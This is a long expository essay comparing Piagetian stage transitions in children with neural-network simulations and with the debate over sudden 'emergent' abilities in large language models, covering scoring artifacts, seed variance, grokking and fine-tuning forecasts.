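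The evidence on variability was weaker. Only one of three measures distinguished the children in transition. These children did give inconsistent answers when they met the same problem twice, but children who mostly guessed did so more. Frequent switching between strategies did not distinguish the transitional children either. The measure that worked was Anna's strategy of answering "equal" to everything. The transitional children accounted for 15 of its 27 uses, and seven of them used it just before they began to conserve. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggest that these children had just discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and were applying the discovery too widely. If so, some children who always say "the same" are further along than they look, which would only show if they were tested again a few weeks later. The strategy was rare, though, making up 6% of the transitional children's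 sessions, compared with about 5% for the children who mostly guessed and 1 to 3% for the rest.

The third experiment looked for hysteresis. The experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, then 20, 40 and 80 cm, and then shortened it through the same lengths, asking each time whether it weighed the same as another ball. Of 65 children, 43 were right throughout, so few could show the effect. Van der Maas and Molenaar counted 11 response patterns as hysteresis or jumps. Only two showed the expected delay, in which the child changed answers at one length as the sausage grew and changed back at a shorter length as it shrank. In five patterns the child changed back too early, which they called strange. One child changed at the same point both ways, and three changed only once. One of the two children with the expected delay switched between two wrong answers, first saying that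 the ball was heavier and then that the sausage was, so only one child clearly showed the hysteresis their model predicts, between right and wrong answers.

A computer version with liquid did little better, producing four hysteresis patterns and two jumps among 80 children. Van der Maas and Molenaar accept that these results are not conclusive, and they would expect only children in transition to show hysteresis. They also see a rough version of the same test in Piaget's habit of arguing against whatever the child had said. If the other state exists, one argument might push the child into it and a second might push the child back.

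These experiments did not test whether cognitive capacity is the right second input. Most of the signs concern only the child's answers, so finding them supports a jump of some kind but does not show what causes it. The model therefore does not yet meet Brainerd's requirement of a cause that researchers can measure separately.

### The balance-scale study

Jansen and van der Maas looked for the same signs on a larger scale in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). They gave paper versions of the balance problem to 314 children aged 6 to 10, and an adapted version to another 302, to study the move from Rule I to Rule II, when children begin to take account of distance. They reported two peaks, a sparse middle, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They did not find the fifth sign, divergence, which would have meant that children's scores split more sharply into two groups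 when there were more weights on the beam.

Schapiro and McClelland examined the first experiment's results child by child and came to a different view. On a set of five problems where Rule I earns one point and Rule II earns four, 155 of 298 children scored one and 73 scored four, forming two clear peaks, but 38 scored two or three. The children then worked through more problems and took a matching set. Of the 54 who had scored one and now did better, 20 moved straight to four, but 31 moved only to two or three.

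In the hysteresis test, both sides had equal weights, and the difference in distance grew from problem to problem and then shrank again. Most children kept to one rule throughout. Seven showed hysteresis, starting to use distance at a large difference and giving it up at a smaller one. Twenty-six began to use distance partway through and never stopped. Another 11 started and stopped at the same difference, as one would expect of a child who takes some account of distance but needs a large enough difference for it to matter. Jansen and van der Maas also included a control in which only the shade of the weights changed. No child showed hysteresis there, but nine still made a sudden jump. A child may therefore start using distance partway through a test for reasons unrelated to the size of the difference.

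Schapiro and McClelland argue that most of the jumps were small. Half of the 26 jumps came when the difference went from one peg to two, where a child who was already somewhat sensitive to distance would need only a slight nudge. Eleven children jumped only when the difference reached four or five, which looks much more like suddenly adopting a new rule. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that the change is gradual for most children and may be abrupt for a few.

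The disagreement is partly about what it means to follow a rule. Suppose a child says the beam will balance when the distances differ by one peg, but picks the correct side when they differ by four. On Siegler's scheme, this child has used Rule I and then Rule II, and we have to explain why a larger difference would make the child switch rules. On the graded view, the child gives distance a little influence in both cases. An experiment by Anderson and Cuneo, which Gelman and Baillargeon describe, favours the graded view for younger children. They asked children of five and older to rate how happy a child would be to eat rectangular cookies of various sizes. The five-year-olds' ratings depended on both height and width, although children of that age seem to judge by height alone when an experimenter pours water.

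Hysteresis is the main obstacle to the gradual account, because smooth growth alone doesn't produce it. But if answering the early problems makes a child pay more attention to distance, the child will keep using distance as the difference shrinks again, without any jump between stable states. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996), Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had already looked for the signs of a jump in a neural network, and Schapiro and McClelland produced hysteresis in one by letting its attention shift slightly during the test. Jansen and van der Maas's design cannot separate this kind of learning from a real jump. A version that began with the largest difference, shrank it and then increased it again might help separate them, because a child who simply learns to attend to distance should never go back to ignoring it.

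Van der Maas now writes that "whether I succeeded in proving the stage theory is debatable". The jumps he and Molenaar recorded over seven months were all on liquid problems. A stage theory in Piaget's general sense most needs evidence that a child who jumps on one task soon jumps on others. Testing the same 24 children on length, weight and class inclusion every three weeks would have shown whether this happened.

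## Small neural networks trained on conservation problems

Training changes a neural network's weights gradually. If a network's answers to conservation problems still changed abruptly, then gradual learning could also produce jumps like those van der Maas and Molenaar recorded in children. Between the late 1980s and 2009, several psychologists trained networks on Piaget's tasks to see whether the answers would change abruptly. Many of these networks had fewer than a hundred weights, and their input was a short list of numbers instead of pictures or words.

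### How Shultz's networks learned

In *A Generative Neural Network Analysis of Conservation* (1996), the McGill University psychologist Thomas Shultz described each row of objects by its length and its density, or how tightly the objects were packed. Length times density gives the number of objects. The table shows how his four kinds of change affect a row of four objects.

| Change to the row | Length | Density | Number |
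|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Add one | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Take one away | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Stretch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Squeeze | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |

For each problem, the network received the length and density of both rows before and after the change, which row had changed, and which of the four changes it was. It had to answer which row had more, or that they were equal, and the training program then supplied the right answer. Shultz's later chapter *Developmental Transitions* (2003) explains that some problems began with unequal rows because otherwise a network could do well by always answering "equal", as Anna did.

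The learning rule, cascade-correlation, makes the network grow as it learns:

1. The network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs, and the program adjusts these connections to reduce the errors.
2. When adjusting them no longer helps, the program trains some spare units so that their activity rises and falls with the remaining errors.
3. It installs the unit that tracks the errors best, fixes that unit's incoming connections permanently, and goes back to adjusting the connections to the outputs.

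Each new unit receives signals from the inputs and from the units added before it, so it can build on what they compute. Shultz compared the adjustments to Piaget's accommodation, in which a child's thinking adapts to new information, and the added units to the deeper reorganizations Piaget described. He noted that computer scientists had designed the rule for engineering, without Piaget in mind.

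### Where the length bias came from

Shultz's networks moved from nonconserving to conserving answers, and got problems with few items right before problems with more, as children do. Early in training, they conserved more often when Shultz gave them no information about how the changed row looked. Young children also conserve more often when a screen hides the changed row.

Children solve conservation problems with counters before those with liquid, and Shultz reproduced this order too. He added random noise to the correct answers for continuous quantities, on the grounds that such quantities are hard to estimate. This result is weaker evidence, because a network will almost inevitably learn more slowly from noisy answers.

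The most informative effect was the bias towards length. The networks chose the longer row early in training, later began to take account of density, and finally combined the two. Shultz traced the bias to the training examples, in which adding an object made a row longer without changing its density, so longer rows often did have more objects.

He then trained networks on examples in which length stayed constant and density changed. For instance, adding one object to the row of four would leave its length at 2 and raise its density to 2.5. These networks showed no length bias. The bias therefore came from a regularity in the training examples, not the learning rule.

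Children seem likely to acquire the length bias in the same way as the networks, though this depends on what they see. Adding a plate to a row on a table, for example, usually makes the row longer. Shultz's explanation also fits the idea that very young children have no length bias because they have not yet learned that length goes with number.

### Accuracy and sudden gains

*Developmental Transitions* describes a version with 600 possible problems. Shultz trained each network on 420 of them and tested it on another 100. After training, the networks got almost all the training problems right and an average of 95% of the test problems, so they had not just memorised answers. But the test problems had the same format and range of sizes as the training problems, which makes this near transfer. Gelman's children showed broader transfer when they applied what they had learned about chips and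 sticks to liquid and clay.

In the network whose progress Shultz plotted, the score rose sharply after the program added the second unit, and a statistical analysis found a large jump in the networks generally. In *A computational analysis of conservation*, Shultz (1998) attributed the jumps to new internal representations of the changes made to the rows. As training went on, the networks relied less on how the rows looked and more on which row had changed and how, much as Siegler's five-year-olds had to learn to do.

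A comparison in the 2003 chapter shows why accuracy alone could not have revealed this. Shultz gave the same problems to C4.5, a program that learns a branching series of questions leading to an answer, and it got only 35% of the untrained problems right. When he recoded lengths and densities as comparisons, such as "the left row is longer", it got all of them right.

The questions C4.5 had learned, however, never covered which row had been changed or how. One of its rules was that if the left row was longer before the change and shorter after it, the left row has more. Shultz counted this against C4.5 as a model of children. The result also means that a system can score 100% on new conservation problems without using any information about the transformation.

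### McClelland's network and the 1996 test

McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe an earlier network that James McClelland built for the balance-scale problem. For each side of the scale, it had one input for each possible number of weights, from one to five, and one for each possible distance. Nothing in the inputs indicated that four weights are more than three, so the network had to learn the order from examples.

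The weight inputs fed two hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs) and the distance inputs fed two others. One output stood for "left side down" and the other for "right side down", and both being half on stood for a balanced beam. After each example, the program changed every connection in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error.

McClelland included many extra examples in which the weights on both sides were equally far from the centre. He assumed that children often lift different numbers of things but rarely place things at measured distances from a pivot. With this training, the network first judged by weight, as in Siegler's Rule I, and later took account of distance. It never settled into Rule IV, the correct rule, but alternated between it and Rule III.

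McClelland and Jenkins also used this kind of network to simulate a training study, which bears on the dispute over whether teaching helps only children who are nearly ready. Siegler had found that eight-year-olds who used Rule I often improved after feedback on problems where weight and distance conflict, while five-year-olds who used the same rule did not. McClelland and Jenkins represented the five-year-olds with a network that had gone through its examples 20 times, and the eight-year-olds with one that had gone through them 40 times.

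When both networks got extra conflict problems, only the "older" one quickly moved to Rule II. Its connections already distinguished between distances, though too weakly to affect its answers. So two learners can fail a test in the same way but benefit differently from a short lesson, even when neither had the full ability beforehand.

Raijmakers and colleagues rebuilt McClelland's network and tested it for the signs of a jump that the cusp model predicts. They found no evidence of a stage transition and concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the results the same analysis had given for children.

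Raijmakers and colleagues then tested the network on discrimination shifts. In such an experiment, a learner might find out that black shapes are right and white ones wrong, whatever their size. The experimenter then changes the rule, so that either white shapes or large shapes become right. A learner who goes by colour can easily switch to white. A learner who has only linked each of the four shapes to an answer must relearn every link for white, but only two for large, because the large black shape is still right and the small white one still wrong. The researchers concluded that the network's learning was compatible with stimulus-response links, and not with the rules that Piaget's successors had in mind.

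### Replies to the test

Schapiro and McClelland agreed that the original network fell short. They tested ten copies of it at 56 points in training, using the balance problems that Jansen and van der Maas had given children. The scores formed two peaks, but the 560 test sessions produced no sudden jumps or hysteresis. Either would have been nearly impossible because the network's connections were frozen during each test.

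They therefore added a little random variation to each unit, since people do not always respond in the same way, and let the network's attention to weight and to distance change after each answer. If the outputs were 0.83 for "left" and 0.21 for "right", for example, the program counted this as "left" and adjusted attention so that the outputs moved towards 1 and 0. The network got no outside feedback, so these adjustments only made its own answers more definite.

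| Pattern as the difference in distance grew and shrank | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Started and stopped using distance at the same point | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network showed about as much hysteresis as the children did, although most of its changes were small. This strengthens the case that hysteresis in children need not result from a stage shift.

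The network is less convincing as a full account of what children do, partly because Schapiro and McClelland chose the additions after seeing what the original lacked. In test sessions that started with a Rule I score and then improved, the network stopped at an intermediate score 89% of the time, compared with 57% for the children. Five children started using distance when the difference reached four pegs and then kept using it, which the network never did.

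There was a separate argument about the networks that add units. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, applied cascade-correlation to the balance scale. Of 16 networks, 11 went through all four of Siegler's rules in order. Two stopped at Rule III, and the other three skipped a rule, slipped back or stopped early. The sequence depended on extra training examples with equal distances. Without them, the networks went straight to Rule III.

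In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007), Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues trained networks with the same learning rule and found that the networks learned some rules but did not master multiplying weight by distance. They classified the answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups with similar response patterns, whereas Shultz and colleagues had used Siegler's scoring. Schapiro and McClelland object that the results of latent class analysis can depend on the constraints a researcher imposes. The disagreement over whether these networks reached Rule IV is therefore at least partly about how to score them.

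The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that learning can only combine concepts a learner already has, and that a mind can become more powerful only if maturation adds to its resources. In *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (2004), Raijmakers and Molenaar object that a network that adds units is an example of Fodor's claim, not an answer to it.

A different kind of network sorts patterns into categories without being given the answers. In one such network, small changes in the range of the internal connections could cause a switch from one active category unit to several, with no new units added. This was a true discontinuity of the kind the cusp model describes. But the network sorted only a handful of patterns and did no conservation or balance-scale problems, so the result shows that a network can make such a jump, but not that children's jumps arise that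 way.

### Changing a network's size and training

In *Modelling individual variability in cognitive development* (2009), Thomas, Richardson and colleagues tested whether networks need to add hidden units to improve suddenly on conservation problems. They used Shultz's problems with a network that had a fixed set of four hidden units. Between the 100th and 200th pass through the examples, its score on untrained problems rose from 36.2%, about chance with three possible answers, to 61.7%. A network can therefore improve rapidly without adding units. But the researchers did not test the networks between those two points, so they could not distinguish a sudden jump from a quick but smooth climb. Van der Maas and Molenaar had the same difficulty because their sessions were three weeks apart.

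They then varied the networks and their training, and did the same with a balance-scale network.

| Variation | Conservation | Balance scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 hidden units in one layer instead of 4 | Earlier, slightly larger jump | Same sequence of rules |
| Three layers of hidden units instead of one | Later, smaller jump, then a second one | Most intermediate rules skipped |
| Slower learning | Jump shrank from about 25 points to 8 | Same sequence, later |
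| Narrower range of examples | Little effect | One-layer network stopped at Rule III, deeper ones reached Rule IV |
| Units that respond less sharply | Under 40% of training problems right at the end | Not tried |

The result for slower learning matters most for the argument about stages, because changing only the learning speed made the same network's progress look more like a stage shift or more like gradual learning. A child who improves gradually and one who improves abruptly might therefore be learning in the same way.

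Thomas and colleagues also found that the early balance-scale rules depended on McClelland's design. When they let weight and distance feed the same hidden units, the network showed no strong sign of Rule I or Rule II. One network they followed individually moved ahead, slipped back to Rule III and then advanced again, much as Siegler's children returned to older strategies.

### Simulating Gelman's lesson with rules

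Simon, Klahr and Newell (1992), in *The Role of Measurement in the Construction of Conservation Knowledge*, wrote the steps of a child's reasoning into a program, Q-Soar, to simulate Gelman's 1982 training study. They theorized that children learn conservation by measuring small sets. Q-Soar finds the number of objects in a row of three or four before and after a change. If the numbers match, it stores the conclusion that spreading a row leaves its number the same, which it can then apply to rows too long for it to count. Piaget had held the opposite, that children must conserve before they can measure.

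The version of Q-Soar modeling four-year-olds always checked the number after a change. The version modeling three-year-olds treated a visible change as a change in number, and checked only if something conflicted with that. Two rows created such a conflict because their numbers matched but their lengths differed, so the model checked and learned, whereas a single row did not trigger a check.

| Training | Three-year-olds right | Q-Soar, age three | Four-year-olds right | Q-Soar, age four |
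|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted two rows before and after a change | 71% | Right | 70% | Right |
| Counted one row before and after a change | 9% | Wrong | 46% | Right |
| Saw no change | 6% | Wrong | 15% | Wrong |

Gelman had predicted that counting one row would not help, and the four-year-olds' 46% is evidence for the measurement theory. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that Q-Soar either learned or did not, whereas the children succeeded only partly. They also wrote the difference between the ages into the program, so it does not explain why four-year-olds start to check. By contrast, McClelland's network reaches its "older" state by training on more examples, though it cannot state what it has learned as a rule.

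### What the small networks imply for large models

These experiments show that repeated small adjustments can produce a rapid gain on problems outside the training set, so a rapid gain during a large model's training is not by itself evidence of a new kind of reasoning. Claims about scaling, however, are mostly about model size. Thomas and colleagues found that wider networks improved sooner, while deeper ones improved in a different way. But their networks had between 4 and 20 hidden units, and the results are not evidence that either pattern would hold for models with billions of weights.

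The tasks were also much easier in one respect. Shultz's networks received the kind of change, such as stretching or adding, as a labelled input, and they trained only on conservation problems. A large model has to work out what happened to the row from words or images, and it has usually trained on material about many subjects. For the same reasons, the failure of McClelland's network on the 1996 test is weak evidence that larger networks with different designs learn only links between stimulus and response.

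Shultz's second set of examples is the part of this work most worth copying. He guessed which feature of the training caused the length bias, changed it, and the bias disappeared. Psychologists cannot raise a child in a world where adding a plate never lengthens the row, and retraining a very large model to test one guess is expensive, but researchers can run such tests on smaller models.

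## The dispute over sudden gains in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a few characters) of a text. When developers make these models bigger and train them on more text, the models' prediction error falls in a very regular way. But their scores on particular tasks can stay near zero or near the level of guessing through several increases in size and then climb steeply. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such a climb is more like a stage shift, gradual learning or a task artifact.

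### Abilities that smaller models lacked

An emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which adds that such an ability cannot be predicted by extending the trend of the smaller models' scores. The paper uses "scale" mainly to mean the amount of computation used in training and the number of parameters, or weights, which rose together in most of the models it compared.

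On an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives accuracies for three-digit addition alone of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

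Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or its training on text in one direction was to blame, and they proposed training a model in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. Further scaling therefore helped on this test, but it may not eventually help on every task. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of the time scored no better than chance.

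Factors besides size also mattered. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues thought that PaLM's better training data might explain this, though nobody had tested each difference between the models separately.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

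| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily in the first column, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily. Scores for whole answers hardly change at first and then rise sharply. A short test makes the early scores look even flatter. A model in the first row would score zero on more than half of twenty-question tests, and a researcher might conclude that it completely lacked the ability.

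Schaeffer and colleagues tied this to scale by assuming that a model's average error per token, called its loss, falls as a power of its number of parameters *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, with α below zero, and *p* = exp(−loss).

As *N* grows, the loss shrinks towards zero and *p* rises smoothly towards 1. Raising *p* to the power of the answer's length produces a curve like the published ones. They acknowledged that mistakes on different tokens are not independent, but thought the approximation was good enough to reproduce the general shape.

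The three-digit sums fit this explanation quite well. If every answer had four digits and the model got each one right independently, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that it got about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, whole-answer accuracy rose about three times as fast per doubling of size as it had from 6 to 13 billion. Under these assumptions, accuracy per digit rose only a little over half as fast as it had before, though three points are too few to establish a trend.

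Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, performance improved fairly smoothly with model size. They also kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also examined the emergent abilities that Wei listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under two kinds of scoring. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51 scores 0, 0 and 1. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared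 under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, so it gives partial credit.

In their last test, they produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to emerge suddenly. Researchers could also find a jump by accident in BIG-Bench, because its roughly 220 tasks, 40 kinds of scoring and 10 families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations to look through.

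Schaeffer and colleagues said that large models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones seemed to be mirages. Schaeffer made a broader claim in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, accepting that bigger models perform better but saying there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts.

### Gains that remain with partial credit

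Berti and colleagues object that the partial credit used in this analysis can reward the wrong thing. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. This is a fair criticism, since a model could improve its partial-credit score without getting much better at arithmetic. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis, which made a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look smooth. This is less convincing, because the scoring explanation also predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis, though not one that comes without warning.

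Their third objection is to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. The formula divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models, and a result over 100 counted as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. The strict cutoff may have excluded some jumps, but it doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from Wei's list.

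The strongest replies come from experiments that used partial credit and still found a change of direction. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve question sets in English and Chinese. They plotted the scores against training loss. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the actual next token an average probability of about 11%, using a geometric mean, which counts bad misses heavily.

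On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On MMLU, the English exam collection, accuracy until then stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Du and colleagues then rescored both exam collections by the probability the model gave to the right option, and found the same flat stretch and later rise. The Brier score improved somewhat during the flat stretch, but they argued that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

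The rise after the threshold was gradual, so the curve bends at that point but doesn't jump. This is a problem for the scoring explanation, under which partial credit should reveal steady improvement from the beginning. It also doesn't fit well with the kind of jump van der Maas and Molenaar looked for in children, in which no intermediate score is stable.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, and a small model trained for longer could match a bigger one. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower training loss have and models with higher loss lack. But loss isn't a complete substitute for size either. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks.

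Partial credit also removes only one kind of task artifact. A model may have the knowledge a question requires but not yet have learned how multiple-choice questions work, and then giving it credit for its probabilities won't help much. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea directly from research on children and compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Models did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the gap between small and large models, much as Piaget's questioning may have exaggerated the gap between younger and older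 children.

Other experiments have found sharp changes without relying on exam questions. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large amount of ordinary web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, a model learned essentially none of the facts, even after it had been trained on each one thousands of times. The change was sharp both as the proportion rose and as the model grew, and it appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including ones based on word length and vocabulary, jumped together in small models.

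Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp change in performance with model size on any of them. This is good evidence about the general trend, but the data combine models from many developers. If each model family jumped at a different size, the combined curve could still be smooth, as when researchers average the scores of children who change at different ages.

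### Training the same model many times

Most curves of this kind have one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what such curves miss by training many copies of small models, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of a model at every size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The models wrote the answers backwards and had hints about the position of each digit. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped.

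A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose successful copies score 90% and unsuccessful ones 10%.

| Model size | Copies that succeed, out of 100 | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 | 10% | 18% |
| Second | 30 | 10% | 34% |
| Third | 60 | 90% | 58% |
| Largest | 90 | 90% | 82% |

A developer who trained only one model at each size would have about a one in three chance of seeing failures at the first two sizes and successes at the last two, which would look like a sudden ability. About one time in four, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

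Zhao and colleagues guarded against the scoring problem by measuring each copy's worst error on any token, which changes continuously. The copies still fell into two groups. But the researchers did find a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with a single layer could add numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never longer ones, however wide the layer was. Some copies succeeded once the models had three layers. Most copies succeeded only at a larger size, so someone who trained one model at each size would probably overestimate the threshold.

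Their experiment with English questions is closer to the problem of children who pass for the wrong reason. A model had to turn a statement such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" It could learn the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Every question in training fitted both rules. The test worked like a control item because it used sentences where the rules disagree, such as "The unicorn that can sing does move". Models that always used the correct rule scored 100%, and those that always used the shortcut scored 0%.

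With three layers, most of the 80 copies scored around 70%, which suggests that they had not settled on either rule. The six-layer copies were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some used the wrong rule and scored 0%. If a researcher had trained only one of the copies that scored 0% and compared it with a smaller model, scaling would have seemed to reduce accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train 80 copies of a larger language model from scratch, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, randomly reset its top layer 80 times, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at least about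 25%.

The group near zero had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. So the clearest evidence of two peaks in a real language model mainly reflects learning the format of a test, rather than acquiring knowledge or a new way of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues expected this, since they think the format drives the sudden gains on MMLU. The copies also shared nearly all of their earlier training, which makes them more like children from one classroom than children raised separately.

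Van der Maas found two peaks in children's conservation scores too. The networks show that this pattern can arise among learners that differ only by chance, whereas the children also differed in age and experience.

### Sudden success and gradual change inside the network

Researchers can follow one network through its training, as Siegler followed individual children. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small networks, training them on part of the table for a mathematical operation and testing them on the rest. The networks first memorised the training items while doing badly on the others. Much later in training, when they had almost no error left to correct on the training items, their accuracy on the others rose from chance to nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

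In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added two numbers and gave the remainder after dividing by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They found that the trained network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. They then measured how much of this mechanism was present at each point in training, and saw it build up gradually while the network was still failing on new items. Its score on these items shot up only near the end, when training removed the weights the network had used for memorising.

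In this case, a researcher who saw only the test scores would have dated the change much too late. Similarly, a child's hands may show the width of a glass while the child talks only about its height. But a gesture is much weaker evidence than a mechanism that researchers can take apart, which they can do with a model's weights but not with a child's mind.

Grokking does not settle whether large models change in the same way. These networks were tiny, learned one exact operation, and trained for far longer than they needed to memorise their examples. Large language models usually stop training well short of fitting all their text. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might fully fit some patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest, which would make grokking on particular skills possible. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking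 outside arithmetic, on questions that require combining several real-world facts, after adding more facts to the model's training data.

### Forecasting a gain by fine-tuning a smaller model

If a small model fails a test, a researcher can give it some extra training on that kind of problem, called fine-tuning, much as Gelman trained children who failed to conserve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to forecast when larger models would succeed without it.

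They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and saved versions from different points in training. They used four tests: MMLU, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions, and one that asks whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion versions were at or very near the level of guessing on all four, and the larger models eventually passed it. The forecast took four steps:

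1. Fine-tune the 3-billion versions on different amounts of practice material, down to a few hundred examples.
2. For each amount, find the training loss at which scores begin to rise. With more practice, weaker versions began to succeed.
3. Fit a curve that relates this starting point to the amount of practice.
4. Extend the curve back to the handful of examples that a model would normally see in its instructions, and read off where an untuned model should begin to succeed.

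All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. Snell and colleagues then left out the better 3-billion-parameter versions to see how early they could have made the forecasts. They could forecast MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the computation that success required, and the other two tests from models trained with about half. They note that OpenAI forecast some GPT-4 scores from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, but on tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve.

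These forecasts were of results that already existed, but Snell and colleagues also made one they could not check, for a difficult programming test on which LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost no problems. They estimated that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a different approach that uses partial credit. In one large set of experiments, partial-credit scores from models trained with only 0.01% of the final computation made results on five tests, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable. A small model's MMLU score may therefore contain useful information even when it looks flat.

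Forecasting a gain doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites Snell and colleagues as showing that smaller models have abilities they cannot access, but Snell and colleagues left the question open. Their additional experiments on MMLU help a little. They tried giving the models five worked examples instead of none, and training a short string of numbers to place before each question without changing any weights. Neither moved the point at which models began to succeed. If the models had only misunderstood what the questions were asking for, we would expect at least one of these to help.

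Changing the weights did work, even when Snell and colleagues used the most limited version of a method called LoRA. For a block of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this version trains only about 2,000 numbers instead of a million, yet it moved the starting point about as far as full fine-tuning did. This suggests that the models already had much of what they needed.

But that is a weaker claim than saying the ability was there. Fine-tuning could strengthen a half-formed skill, as extra lessons did in McClelland's "older" balance-scale network. More examples helped weaker models, which fits this reading, but the result would look the same if weaker models had the ability and needed more practice to uncover it.

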